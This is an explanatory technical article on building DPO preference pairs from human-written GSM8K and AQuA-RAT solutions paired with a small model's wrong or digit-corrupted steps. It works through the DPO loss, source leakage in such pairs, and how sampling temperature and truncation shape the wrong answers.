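# DPO preference pairs built from gold rationales and a small model's wrong answers

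## Rationales, preference pairs and the DPO loss

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) is a method for adjusting a language model after its general training. It uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, and training should make the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) presented it as a simpler way of fitting models to human judgments about summaries and chat replies. Others applied it to reasoning tasks such as school mathematics, where an answer is right or wrong and people don't have to be asked which of two responses they prefer. One easy way to get pairs for such tasks is to use a person's worked solution as the chosen response and a small language model's wrong answer as the rejected one. *PORT* (Lahlou, Abubaker and Hacid, 2024) built pairs this way from school mathematics problems.

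### Worked solutions and where they come from

A rationale is a worked solution of a few sentences that starts from the question and ends with the answer. *Program Induction by Rationale Generation* (2017) compares it to the working that examiners require from students. A gold rationale is the reference solution for a problem, usually written by a person. The DPO literature also uses "rationale" to mean an explanation of why one response is better than another, as in *Data-Centric Human Preference with Rationales for Direct Preference Alignment* (2024). Gold rationales solve the problem without commenting on other answers.

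Two datasets supply most of the gold rationales relevant here. GSM8K, which Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues released in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), holds about 8,500 school word problems that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. Lahlou and colleagues count 7,473 problems for training and 1,319 for testing. According to *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), contractors wrote the problems, other contractors solved them, and a problem was included if the two answers matched. Cobbe and colleagues estimate that fewer than 2 percent of the problems contain breaking errors, but this estimate is based on agreement about answers, so it is weaker evidence about the steps in between. The writers were told to explain their work as fully as they could, in their own styles. Many solutions also include arithmetic in double angle brackets for a calculator program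 to read. In a typical problem, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the solver must find the total. The gold rationale halves 48 to get 24, adds 48 and 24, and gives the answer as 72.

AQuA-RAT is larger and messier. It has about 100,000 algebra problems, each with five answer options and a rationale. One problem is to find the probability of drawing two kings from a pack of 52 cards. Its rationale is that 6 of the 1,326 possible pairs of cards are pairs of kings, so the probability is 6/1,326, or 1/221, which is option C. According to *Program Induction by Rationale Generation*, the collection began with 34,202 seed problems of the sort found in graduate admission tests. Crowd workers then added some 70,000 more. Each worker saw five seed problems and wrote a new one similar to one of them, and some changed little beyond the numbers. Cobbe and colleagues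 fault the dataset for this heavy reuse of templates and for poor quality control of its written solutions. The test set that Lahlou and colleagues use has only 254 questions, so one question changes a score by 0.4 percentage points.

### Imitating right answers

The simplest thing to do with gold rationales is to imitate them. A language model assigns a probability to each next token (a word or piece of a word) given the text so far, and the probability of a whole response is the product of these. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) adjusts the model to make given responses more probable, token by token. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ the loss is

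$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model under training, which this literature calls the policy. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, show that minimising this loss on average is the same as bringing the policy's distribution of responses as close as possible to the expert's, by one standard measure of distance. SFT is imitation in quite a literal sense.

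The written steps are worth imitating because they can improve a model's accuracy. Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 6 billion parameters on GSM8K, and it solved 20.6 percent of the test problems when trained to show its working, but 5.2 percent when trained to state the answer directly.

But SFT doesn't train the model on examples of mistakes. It lowers the probability of wrong answers only because probabilities must sum to one, and the probability a gold rationale gains may not come from the model's most likely errors. Lahlou and colleagues also cite criticisms from earlier work that SFT can leave too little probability on other correct solutions and high probability on undesirable text. Their SFT run on the 11-billion-parameter model Falcon2-11B raised GSM8K accuracy from 54.66 to 55.43 percent but lowered AQuA-RAT accuracy from 31.50 to 30.71 percent. They attribute the drop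 to overfitting to GSM8K. A difference of two questions out of 254 is weak evidence for that, though a shorter SFT run did do better on AQuA-RAT (33.46 percent).

In *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, Hamdan and Yuret (2025) test more cleanly whether wrong answers help. They trained one copy of a model on correct answers to multiple-choice science questions and a second copy on incorrect ones, then scored each option by the difference between the two log-probabilities. Accuracy rose from 60 to 66 percent with the first copy alone, and to 81 percent with both. Most of the gain came from increasing the number of wrong answers from 64 to 128, which added nearly 15 points. Training on correct answers had made those answers more likely but had barely reduced the likelihood of plausible wrong ones, and the second copy corrected for this. Plausible wrong answers helped most, but even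 using text from an unrelated benchmark as the wrong answers raised accuracy to about 70 percent.

This is good evidence that errors contain information that correct answers do not, but weaker evidence for pairing gold rationales with a small model's output. Hamdan and Yuret did not use DPO, and their models ranked short options instead of writing solutions. In the main experiment, the right and wrong options also came from the same question, so who wrote an option was little help in telling whether it was right.

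### From preferences to the DPO loss

DPO puts the right and the wrong response into one loss. The derivation begins with a model of how people choose. The Bradley-Terry model supposes that each response has a numerical reward $r(x,y)$, and that a judge who compares two responses prefers the first with probability

$$P(\text{first preferred}) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}} = \sigma(r_1-r_2), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

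where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the rewards of the two responses.

If two answers have equal rewards, each has a 50 percent chance of being preferred. With a lead of 1, the answer with the higher reward has a 73 percent chance, and with a lead of 2 it has an 88 percent chance. These probabilities depend only on the difference between the rewards, so adding the same constant to both doesn't change them.

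The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, fits a separate reward model to people's choices and then trains the policy to earn high reward, with a penalty for drifting from where it started. The starting point is the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage, usually the model that SFT produced. A constant $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. For any reward function the best policy under this penalty has an exact form:

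$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The optimal policy is the reference model with each response's probability scaled up or down according to that response's reward. $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one, but it can't be computed in practice because it is a sum over every possible response.

Rafailov and colleagues turned this equation around. Solving for the reward gives two terms: $\beta$ times the log of the ratio between the best policy's probability for the response and the reference model's, plus $\beta\log Z(x)$. The second term depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels when one subtracts the reward of one response from that of another. What remains is a quantity that any policy defines, the implicit reward:

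$$\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{p_{\text{policy}}}{p_{\text{reference}}},$$

where $p_{\text{policy}}$ and $p_{\text{reference}}$ are the probabilities that the policy and the reference model give to the response $y$ after the prompt $x$. The implicit reward is positive if training has made the response more likely than it was under the reference model, and negative if training has made it less likely. Write $y_w$ for the chosen response and $y_l$ for the rejected one. The margin is $m = \hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)$, and the DPO loss for the pair is the negative log-probability that Bradley-Terry gives to the recorded preference:

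$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma(m).$$

No separate reward model is necessary, and no sampling during training.

The gradient shows what each update does. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook treatment, gets it from the chain rule. The slope of $-\log\sigma(m)$ is $-\sigma(-m)$, and so

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big].$$

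The bracket pushes the probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected response down. The weight $\sigma(-m)$ scales both changes. It is close to 1 when the policy strongly favours the rejected response, one half when the margin is zero, and close to 0 when the margin is large, so pairs that the policy already separates well contribute almost nothing. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without the weight could cause the model to degenerate.

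### One pair in numbers

Take Natalia's problem with its first step (24 clips in May) already in the prompt. The gold rationale continues "Natalia sold 48+24 = 72 clips altogether in April and May." In an example that Lahlou and colleagues print, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model continues "Natalia sold 24 clips in April", which is false. Suppose the reference model gives the first continuation a log-probability of −12 and the second −9. These figures are invented, but the direction is plausible enough, since short sentences tend to have higher probability. With $\beta = 0.2$, the value in Lahlou and colleagues' experiments, training might pass through states like these:

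| State of the policy | Log-prob. of chosen | Log-prob. of rejected | Implicit rewards (chosen, rejected) | Margin | Loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −12 | −9 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| Early | −11 | −10 | 0.2, −0.2 | 0.4 | 0.513 | 0.40 |
| Later | −11 | −13 | 0.2, −0.8 | 1.0 | 0.313 | 0.27 |
| Later, by another route | −14 | −16 | −0.4, −1.4 | 1.0 | 0.313 | 0.27 |

At the start the policy equals the reference model, so every pair has a margin of zero and a loss of $\log 2$. In the second row the margin is already positive, although the policy still assigns a higher probability to the false sentence than to the true one. The DPO margin measures change from the reference model, so a positive margin does not mean that the policy would now generate the chosen response.

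The last two rows have the same loss, but the true sentence has become more likely than it was at the start in one and less likely in the other. *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (2026) lists three ways the margin can grow: the chosen response becomes more likely, the rejected one becomes less likely, or both become less likely and the rejected one falls further.

### What the loss leaves out

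The inputs to the DPO loss are a prompt, two responses and which response was preferred, but not the reason for the preference. In the example, the rejected sentence is false, but it is also shorter, contains no sum and comes from a different author. Any of these differences can widen the margin. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, describe this as a credit assignment problem, because the more ways two responses differ, the less clear it is which difference the preference was about. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, note that models trained with DPO learn to exploit features such as length and style. They also note that DPO compares whole responses, so one mistake in a long chain of reasoning counts against the correct steps too.

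The order of a pair also doesn't indicate the absolute quality of its responses. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues imagine chosen responses that score 8 out of 10, rejected ones that score 6, and a policy whose own responses already score 9. Making the chosen responses more likely could then make the policy worse. A gold rationale is presumably correct, but it may be terser or clumsier than what a strong current model writes unaided.

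The source of the two texts also matters. A response is on-policy if it was sampled from the model being trained, and off-policy if it came from anywhere else, such as a person or another model.

In the pipeline that Rafailov and colleagues describe, the SFT model that DPO will train generates both responses, and human judges pick the better one. Current pipelines often do the same but replace the human judges with an automatic one. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes sampling four responses per prompt from the SFT model, scoring them with another model, and pairing the best with the worst. The developers also dropped any pair in which one response was more than 1.5 times as long as the other, to avoid rewarding length instead of quality. *DCRM* (2025) sorts preference datasets by whether the two responses in a pair come from the same source.

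Some evidence suggests that on-policy data train better. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh et al., 2024) compared families of training methods and found gains both from sampling on-policy and from explicitly lowering the probability of bad responses. DPO does the second but draws no new samples during training. In *CroCo* (2026), a study of multilingual models, DPO on another model's outputs gained at most 1.7 points over the baseline and often nothing, while DPO on the model's own outputs won in 10 of 14 settings. However, both responses in each off-policy pair came from the same outside model, so the result concerns training on another model's text, not pairing responses from different sources.

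When DPO pairs are built from gold rationales and a small model's errors, the chosen response is a human-written solution, or one step of it, and the rejected response is a wrong answer sampled from the small model. Neither comes from the policy being trained. These pairs are easy to produce because the solutions already exist, a small model takes little compute to run, and each response is labeled by its source, so no judge is needed. But this means the source predicts the label perfectly. The policy can lower the loss by learning to distinguish the habits of the dataset's writers from those of the small model, which may not improve its arithmetic.

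## How a worked solution becomes a set of pairs

The problem serves as the prompt and its gold rationale as the chosen response, so only a worse response, the rejected one, still has to be produced. In PORT, Lahlou and colleagues split each rationale into steps and build a pair around each step, which gives several pairs per rationale.

### Cutting the rationale into steps

Suppose the solution to a question $x$ has $n$ sentences, $z^1,\dots,z^n$, and the last one states the answer. It yields $n$ prompts. The first prompt is the question alone, with the first step as its chosen response. The second is the question followed by the first step, with the second step as its chosen response, and so on:

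$$(x,\; z^1),\quad (x z^1,\; z^2),\quad \dots,\quad (x z^1\cdots z^{n-1},\; z^n).$$

The earlier steps in a prompt always come from the gold rationale, whatever the policy would have written at that point. The 7,473 GSM8K training problems average 4.57 steps each, which gives 34,197 examples.

The rationales need some cleaning first. A raw GSM8K solution contains calculator annotations and ends with four hash marks and the answer. Lahlou and colleagues tried SFT with and without the annotations, found no significant difference and left them out. In the pairs they print, the last line has been turned into a sentence, "The solution to the problem is 72," which counts as a step. If every problem ends with one, these sentences make up 7,473 of the 34,197 examples, or 22 percent. The policy learns little arithmetic from them, since it can usually copy the number from the step before.

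### Asking a small model for the rejected step

The small model continues from the same point as the gold step. Lahlou and colleagues instruct it to write only the next step, in exactly one sentence that starts with "Next step: ". The prompt then gives two worked examples, with that label before every step, followed by the question and the gold steps so far. Generation stops at the first line break or full stop. They make pairs only from outputs that start with the label. They used this prompt with Gemma-2B-it and the chat version of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. The base version of Llama, which isn't trained to follow instructions, got only examples.

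These rules check the form of the output, but they may also damage it. If the stopping rule looks for the full-stop character itself, it cuts a price such as $12.50 after the 12 and leaves a fragment as the rejected response. Nothing in the procedure so far checks that the step is wrong. Lahlou and colleagues saw that the small model sometimes wrote a valid step, so they also randomised the digits in its output. Their main small-model results come from steps altered in this way.

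The "Next step: " label must be removed before training. After the filter, every small-model step starts with it and no gold step does, so the opening words identify the rejected response with certainty. The policy could then lower the loss on every pair by making the phrase less likely. With $\beta = 0.2$, a fall of 10 in the phrase's log-probability adds 2 to the margin even if nothing else changes. The loss drops from 0.693 to 0.127 and the weight on the pair from 0.50 to 0.12, so the arithmetic in the pair has about a quarter of its original influence on training. A fall of 10 makes the phrase about 22,000 times less likely, but training could produce a change this large because the phrase is the same in every pair and all the updates push in the same direction.

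The printed pairs have no label, so Lahlou and colleagues evidently removed it, though they don't list this as a step. Smaller formatting differences can also reveal a step's source. For example, one of the three Llama steps they print for Natalia's problem lacks a final full stop, while all three gold steps have one. The small model's instructions and worked examples also have to be removed, because the DPO prompt should contain only the question and the earlier gold steps.

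### Digit corruption

PORT's second scheme needs no small model at all. It makes the rejected step out of the gold step:

1. If the gold step contains no digits, make no pair from it.
2. Replace each digit with one drawn at random from 0 to 9, all equally likely, and leave every other character alone.
3. If the result is identical to the gold step, draw again.

For the problem about Natalia's clips, Lahlou and colleagues print these pairs:

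| Prompt | Chosen: gold step | Rejected: the same sentence, but with |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Natalia sold 48/2 = 24 clips in May. | 32/4 = 19 |
| Question and step 1 | Natalia sold 48+24 = 72 clips altogether in April and May. | 25+98 = 12 |
| Question and steps 1–2 | The solution to the problem is 72. | 13 |

The two sides have the same wording and the same number of characters, so neither length nor an author's habits can distinguish them. The third rule matters mostly for short steps, because a single-digit step comes back unchanged one time in ten, and the two-digit answer in the last row one time in a hundred. Redrawing can still produce a valid step, such as 3+5 = 8 in place of 5+3 = 8, but that should be rare.

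The scheme's weakness is that it produces implausible errors. Lahlou and colleagues write that a rejected step should ideally be almost correct, or contain a mistake that a person or a language model might make, but hardly anyone would write 25+98 = 12. If all three numbers in a two-digit sum are random, the sum is true about one time in 200, so almost every corrupted sum is plainly false. The numbers 25 and 98 also appear nowhere in Natalia's problem, and a policy could often identify the corrupted step by checking whether its numbers occur in the prompt, without doing the addition. Copying numbers correctly is part of solving word problems, but the scheme never changes the operation, so these pairs contain no case where the solver adds when it should have subtracted. Even so, digit corruption did better on GSM8K than the small-model scheme.

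Both schemes can produce any number of rejected steps for the same prompt. Lahlou and colleagues tried three per gold step, and also mixtures of the two schemes. In another variant, they took the rejected steps from Falcon2-11B after DPO training on digit-corrupted pairs, so the "weak" model was as large as the policy.

### The order of training

SFT comes before DPO. In the main experiments, it trains the base model, Falcon2-11B, for three passes over the gold steps. The resulting model is both the starting policy and the reference model for DPO, which makes one pass over the pairs with $\beta = 0.2$. Both stages use low-rank adaptation, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged.

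When DPO begins, the policy has already trained on every chosen response three times, and only the rejected responses are new to it. Lahlou and colleagues picked DPO's $\beta$, learning rate and number of passes by comparing accuracy on the GSM8K test set, so their scores on that test are probably slightly inflated.

### Single steps or whole solutions

A pair can also consist of two complete solutions. The responses in a step pair share the question and all earlier steps and differ in only one sentence, while those in a whole-solution pair share only the question. They may use different methods from the first line, and one may be three times as long as the other. The rejected solution may also contain several correct steps before its mistake, and DPO penalizes those steps too.

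Whole solutions are much easier to label, though, because a program can compare their final answers with the gold answer. A single step has no such check, and it can be good without resembling the gold step, for instance when the small model takes another valid route. *MDPO* (2025) combines both kinds of pair and uses language models to generate both the preferred and rejected sides. It labels whole solutions right or wrong by their final answers and keeps only questions that have some of each. For single-step pairs, it also uses the final answer to confirm that the corrected step is sound. This takes more sampling than PORT, which already has the gold step.

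Lahlou and colleagues ran one experiment on predicting several steps at once. In the DPO version the chosen response was everything left of the gold rationale, and the rejected response was a digit-corrupted step followed by the rest of the gold rationale:

$$(x z^{1:k-1},\;\; z^{k:n},\;\; \tilde z^{k} z^{k+1:n}),$$

where $\tilde z^k$ is the corrupted step. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 58.30 to 57.01 percent with DPO and, in the matching experiment, from 55.43 to 54.81 percent with SFT. These are differences of about 17 and 8 problems out of 1,319. The sampling error on a single score is about 1.4 points, so the evidence in favour of single steps is thin.

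It also isn't really a test of whole-solution pairs. For the first step of Natalia's problem, the rejected response would claim that 32/4 = 19 and then give the correct sum and the correct answer, 72. DPO then lowers the probability of correct steps that follow a false one, but a small model that makes an early mistake will usually carry it through to a wrong answer.

Lahlou and colleagues saw a larger effect when they put three worked examples in front of each training prompt. DPO accuracy fell to 50.11 percent, while SFT accuracy rose slightly to 55.95 percent.

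### Who writes each side

Several other recipes also take the chosen and rejected responses from different sources. *More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes Intel's orca_dpo_pairs dataset as chosen responses from GPT-4 paired with rejected responses from a 13-billion-parameter Llama model. The dataset has 12,859 pairs, each with a system message, a question and the two responses. As in PORT, the label depends entirely on the source of the text, but nobody had checked the chosen answers as the GSM8K contractors did.

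Argilla's *Clean an existing preference dataset*, a tutorial for data-labelling software, shows how often that assumption holds. GPT-4 Turbo scored both responses in every pair. The Llama response scored higher in about 2,000 pairs and about 4,000 were ties, so the chosen response scored higher in only a little over half. GPT-4 Turbo belongs to the same family as the models that wrote the chosen responses, and if it favours that family's writing, the true number of wrong labels is higher still. Argilla then kept only the pairs without a tie, with a chosen score of at least 8 and with a question from outside the GSM8K training set. A model trained on the remaining 5,922 pairs did better than one trained on the full dataset.

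An earlier study, *Automatic Pair Construction for Contrastive Post-training* (2023), used a similar design, with GPT-4 responses chosen over responses from the older InstructGPT.

In other recipes, the rejected side comes from the policy. In *Orca-Math*, Mitra, Khanpour and colleagues (2024) began with 200,000 synthetic maths problems and a GPT-4 Turbo solution for each. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on these solutions, sampled four solutions per problem from the fine-tuned model, and used GPT-4 to compare each final answer with GPT-4 Turbo's. The chosen solutions were GPT-4 Turbo's and any sampled solutions with a matching answer, and the rejected solutions were the remaining samples. They paired every chosen solution with every rejected one for the same problem. A problem with two matching and two non-matching samples therefore has three chosen solutions and two rejected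 ones, which make six pairs.

For about 80,000 problems, all four samples were right, so there was nothing to reject. For each of these, Mitra and colleagues used wrong solutions to four other problems, one from each, as the rejected responses. Those are easy to reject because they concern different people and quantities. Yet when they left these 80,000 problems out, accuracy on GSM8K after DPO fell from 84.23 to 60.73 percent, below the 79.91 percent of the model before DPO. With KTO, a related method that needs only a good-or-bad label for each response, leaving them out hardly changed accuracy. The contrast suggests that something went wrong in the DPO run, and that the omitted problems were not valuable in themselves.

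Another of their experiments, more directly relevant to gold rationales, removed the student's own correct solutions, so that the teacher wrote every chosen response and the student every rejected one. Accuracy after DPO fell by 2.27 points, to 81.96 percent, and accuracy after KTO fell by the same amount. This fits the concern about pairs in which a response's source reveals its label. But removing those solutions also shrank the dataset (the problem with six pairs now gives two), which may account for part of the loss.

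*InfiAlign* (2025) updates this design by using solutions from the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B as the chosen side and the SFT model's own wrong answers as the rejected side. It selects the problems with the longest solutions, treating length as a sign of difficulty, and then the longest of the wrong answers. *CoME* (2026), which concerns agents that operate mobile phones, takes both sides of the pair from the model's samples if at least one is correct. It uses the reference reasoning as the chosen response only when every sample is wrong, which limits the mismatch between authors to those cases.

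Preference pairs can also come from two models of different sizes, with no reference solution or judge. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) used responses from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model as chosen and responses from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model as rejected. They used these pairs to train an 8-billion-parameter model that was already at least as capable as either. On 11 benchmarks, the trained model matched Tülu 3, an open model whose preference data came from much larger models and a GPT-4o judge. Geng and colleagues argue that the difference in quality between the chosen and rejected responses matters more than the quality of the chosen responses, as long as the chosen responses are not much worse than the output of the model being trained.

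*Olmo 3* (2025), a report on an open family of models, used the same approach on 200,000 prompts with a much wider gap in model size. The chosen responses came from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and the rejected ones from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model. Further SFT on the larger model's reasoning had made the Olmo model worse, but the same text was useful as the chosen response in a pair. The team filtered only the chosen responses because they thought an incorrect rejected response might provide a useful contrast.

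This may not carry over to other models. In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) rebuilt an existing preference dataset with several such pairs of models. The original data, built with many generating models and a judge, raised a 1-billion-parameter model's average over four benchmarks by 4.80 points, while the two-model versions lowered it by 0.14 points on average. The two-model versions lack both the judge and the variety of generating models, so the comparison changes two things at once. Curci and colleagues also found that adding more generating models without a judge recovered part of the gain for most of the models they trained.

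### The whole-solution version in pseudocode

The simplest version of the gold-rationale recipe uses complete solutions. In the code below, `clean` removes calculator annotations and step labels, and puts the final answer into the same closing sentence on both sides. The code uses a draft as a rejected response only if its final answer is wrong. This test keeps valid solutions out of the rejected responses, which PORT does by randomising digits. It also discards drafts that reach the right answer by bad reasoning, and a problem that the small model always solves produces no pair. The DPO settings come from Lahlou and colleagues.

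```
pairs = []

for question, rationale, answer in training_problems:
    chosen = clean(rationale)
    seen = []

    repeat K times:
        draft = small_model.sample(instructions + examples + question)
        rejected = clean(draft)

        if final_answer(rejected) is missing:  continue
        if final_answer(rejected) == answer:   continue
        if rejected in seen:                   continue

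        seen.append(rejected)
        pairs.append((question, chosen, rejected))

policy    = SFT(base_model, questions with cleaned rationales)
reference = frozen_copy(policy)
policy    = DPO(policy, reference, pairs, beta=0.2, epochs=1)
```

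## Sampling wrong answers from a small model

The call to `small_model.sample` in the code above doesn't specify the model, prompt or temperature. These choices determine how many wrong answers the model produces and what kinds of errors they contain. The later filter can't correct for a bad choice because it only compares final answers. It keeps both a solution whose only error is in the last sum and a page of gibberish that ends in a wrong number.

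### The model and the prompt

A small model is cheap to run, and it gets problems wrong without being prompted to. If a model solves a problem 60 percent of the time, four samples have an 87 percent chance of including at least one wrong answer. If it solves the problem 95 percent of the time, the chance is 19 percent with four samples and 79 percent with thirty. Pang, Yuan and colleagues had to plan for this shortage of wrong answers in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (2024), where they trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on its own right and wrong GSM8K solutions. They drew 30 solutions per problem at temperature 0.8 in the first two rounds. They raised the temperature to 1.3 for the last two, hoping that the improved model would still make enough mistakes.

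Sampling repeatedly until the model gets a problem wrong can hurt training. In *Subtle Errors in Reasoning* (2024), more attempts per problem produced pairs of right and wrong answers for more problems, but the trained models did worse. The suggested reason is that the model nearly always solved or nearly always failed the extra problems.

A small model's mistakes may also differ from the policy's. When the prompt contains Natalia's problem and both of its sums, the model only has to state the answer, 72. The 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model instead writes, "Natalia sold 24 clips in April, so she sold 24 clips in May." The policy can usually copy the 72 from the prompt, so it has little to learn from avoiding that sentence. Lahlou and colleagues suspect that larger "weak" models make more informative errors.

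The prompt affects which mistakes the small model can make. Given only the question, the model can choose the wrong method from the first line, but if the prompt also contains the first few gold steps, as in PORT, mistakes can only come after those steps. Worked examples in the prompt mostly set the format of the answer. Lahlou and colleagues got better results from the base version of Llama than from the chat version, but the two also had different prompts.

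### What temperature does to one token

Before the sampler draws the next token, the temperature $T$ reshapes the model's probabilities:

$$p_i^{(T)} = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}},$$

where $p_i$ is the original probability of token $i$. At $T=1$ nothing changes. Lower temperatures concentrate probability on the leading token and higher ones spread it out. The ranking of the tokens stays the same, but the gaps shrink: at $T=2$, a token that was 100 times less likely than another is only 10 times less likely.

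Suppose the next token should be a digit in a sum. The right digit has probability 0.90, one plausible wrong digit has 0.08, and twenty junk tokens that make no sense there have 0.001 each. At $T=1.5$ the formula raises each probability to the power 2/3. The right digit gets a weight of 0.932, the wrong digit 0.186, and the junk tokens 0.01 each, or 0.2 in total. Dividing these weights by their sum, 1.318, gives the probabilities in the third row below.

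| Temperature | Right digit | Plausible wrong digit | All junk tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| 1.5 | 0.71 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.15 | 0.34 |

Raising the temperature produces more wrong answers, but past a certain point nearly all of the increase is junk. Going from 1 to 1.5 adds 6 percentage points to the share of the plausible error and 13 to the share of junk, while going from 1.5 to 2 adds only 1 point to the plausible error and 19 to the junk. The plausible error's share never gets much above 0.15 and starts to fall at a temperature of about 1.9.

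### How junk builds up over a solution

One junk token can spoil a whole solution. Suppose a solution has ten independent points like the one above and the text in between is certain:

| Temperature | All ten right | Wrong, no junk | At least one junk token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 72% | 26% | 1% |
| 1 | 35% | 47% | 18% |
| 1.5 | 3% | 16% | 81% |
| 2 | 0.1% | 1.5% | 98% |

In this toy case, readable wrong solutions are most common near temperature 1. At 1.5, almost every solution is wrong, but five out of six wrong ones contain junk. Longer solutions are more likely to contain junk, and with twenty such points, 96 percent do at 1.5. Real models may do worse, because a junk token becomes part of the text from which the model predicts everything after it.

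Real vocabularies also have far more than twenty unlikely tokens. *Optimizing Temperature for Language Models with Multi-Sample Inference* (2025) uses a toy model with 10 proper tokens and 30,000 improper ones over 512 steps. At temperature 1, an improper token is about 22,000 times less likely than a typical proper one. At temperature 2, it is only about 150 times less likely, while improper tokens outnumber proper ones 3,000 to 1. Past a turning point in temperature, the share of improper tokens rises quickly.

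That point depends on the model. *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (2026) compares thirteen models at temperatures 0.7 and 1.3. On GSM8K, Llama-3.2-3B lost 38 points of accuracy and Llama-3.1-8B lost 30, while none of the others lost more than 12. A temperature that produces a few extra slips in one small model may therefore make another's output unusable, so it helps to read some samples before using a setting from a paper.

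### Cutting off the tail

Truncation removes unlikely tokens before sampling. Top-p sampling keeps the most probable tokens until their total probability reaches a threshold $p$, then rescales their probabilities to sum to 1. Min-p sampling keeps only tokens whose probability is at least a set fraction of the most probable token's.

In the example at temperature 1.5, a min-p of 0.05 sets the threshold at 0.05 × 0.71, or about 0.035. This keeps the plausible wrong digit, at 0.14, and removes the junk tokens, at 0.008 each. The right digit then has a probability of 0.83 and the wrong one 0.17. Over ten such points, 84 percent of solutions are wrong and none contains junk. Without min-p, only 16 percent were both wrong and free of junk.

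Top-p is less reliable here. The two leading digits together hold only 0.85 of the probability at this temperature, so a top-p of 0.9 also lets in seven junk tokens, and junk keeps a 6 percent share. The result also depends on whether the sampler applies top-p before or after the temperature. Before the temperature is applied, the two digits hold 0.98, so a top-p of 0.95 removes all the junk, but a top-p of 0.9 keeps only the right digit and the sampler never makes a mistake. Min-p has the same problem at low temperatures. At a temperature of 0.7, a min-p of 0.05 removes the plausible wrong digit as well, so the sampler produces no wrong answers.

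*An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a model that continues Shakespeare's sonnets. With a top-p of 0.9, quality peaked at a temperature of about 1.5 and became less stable at 2. Sonnet continuations have no right answers, so this shows only that top-p truncation can keep text readable at high temperatures.

### Sorting the errors

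For Natalia's problem, where the answer is 48 + 24 = 72, the wrong answers might look like this. The misreading is a Llama step from Lahlou and colleagues' paper, and the other examples are invented. The last column is an expectation, not a measurement.

| Error | Example | Usual cause | Would the policy make it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic slip | 48+24 = 62 | A plausible wrong digit | Yes, mostly with larger numbers |
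| Wrong plan | 48−24 = 24, so the total is 24 | A weak model, or a wrong turn early on | Yes, on harder problems |
| Misread question | "Natalia sold 24 clips in April" | A weak model | Sometimes, less often if it is strong |
| Incoherent text | "48/2 = the clips ;7 May" | High temperature | Hardly ever at normal settings |
| Cut-off or missing answer | "Natalia sold 48/2 = 24 clips in" | A length limit or stopping rule | Only under a similar limit |

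Arithmetic slips, wrong plans and misreadings are mistakes in reasoning. *Step-Controlled DPO* (Lu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a misreading, in which a solution to a GSM8K problem turns "4 less than a dozen" into 4 × (12 − 4). Incoherent and cut-off answers have more to do with the sampling setup.

It matters whether the policy would make the same error because DPO can only improve the policy's answers by changing what it is likely to write. If the rejected response is garbled text that the policy would almost never produce, training can still widen the margin by making it even less likely, as with the "Next step: " label, but the policy's answers may not change. If the rejected response is instead a mistake that the policy makes one time in ten, lowering its probability reduces a real source of wrong answers. Lahlou and colleagues similarly write that an arbitrary sequence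 of tokens would be invalid but would give the model no useful signal.

Some of the bad samples are easy to remove. *Q-Reflector* (2026), which trains a model to judge whether actions on a screen worked, uses a response as the rejected half of a pair only if it has the required format and the length limit hasn't cut it off. *Hard Negative Sample–Augmented DPO Post-Training for Small Language Models* (Lu, Zhu and Yu, 2025) began with about 600,000 solutions derived from a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model and discarded some 80,000 (13 percent) as empty, truncated or nonsensical before checking any of the mathematics.

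The code's test for a final answer catches many cut-off drafts but misses incoherent ones that still end in a number. A filter on repeated phrases or stray symbols would catch some of those. Keeping the temperature moderate prevents most incoherent drafts.

### Experiments with temperature

Lahlou and colleagues give the small model's prompt, the filter and the stopping rule, but not the sampling temperature. Their runs with three rejected steps per gold step suggest some randomness, though the digit changes would have made the three steps differ even without it. Without the temperature, readers can't tell how many errors came from the small model's weakness and how many from the sampling.

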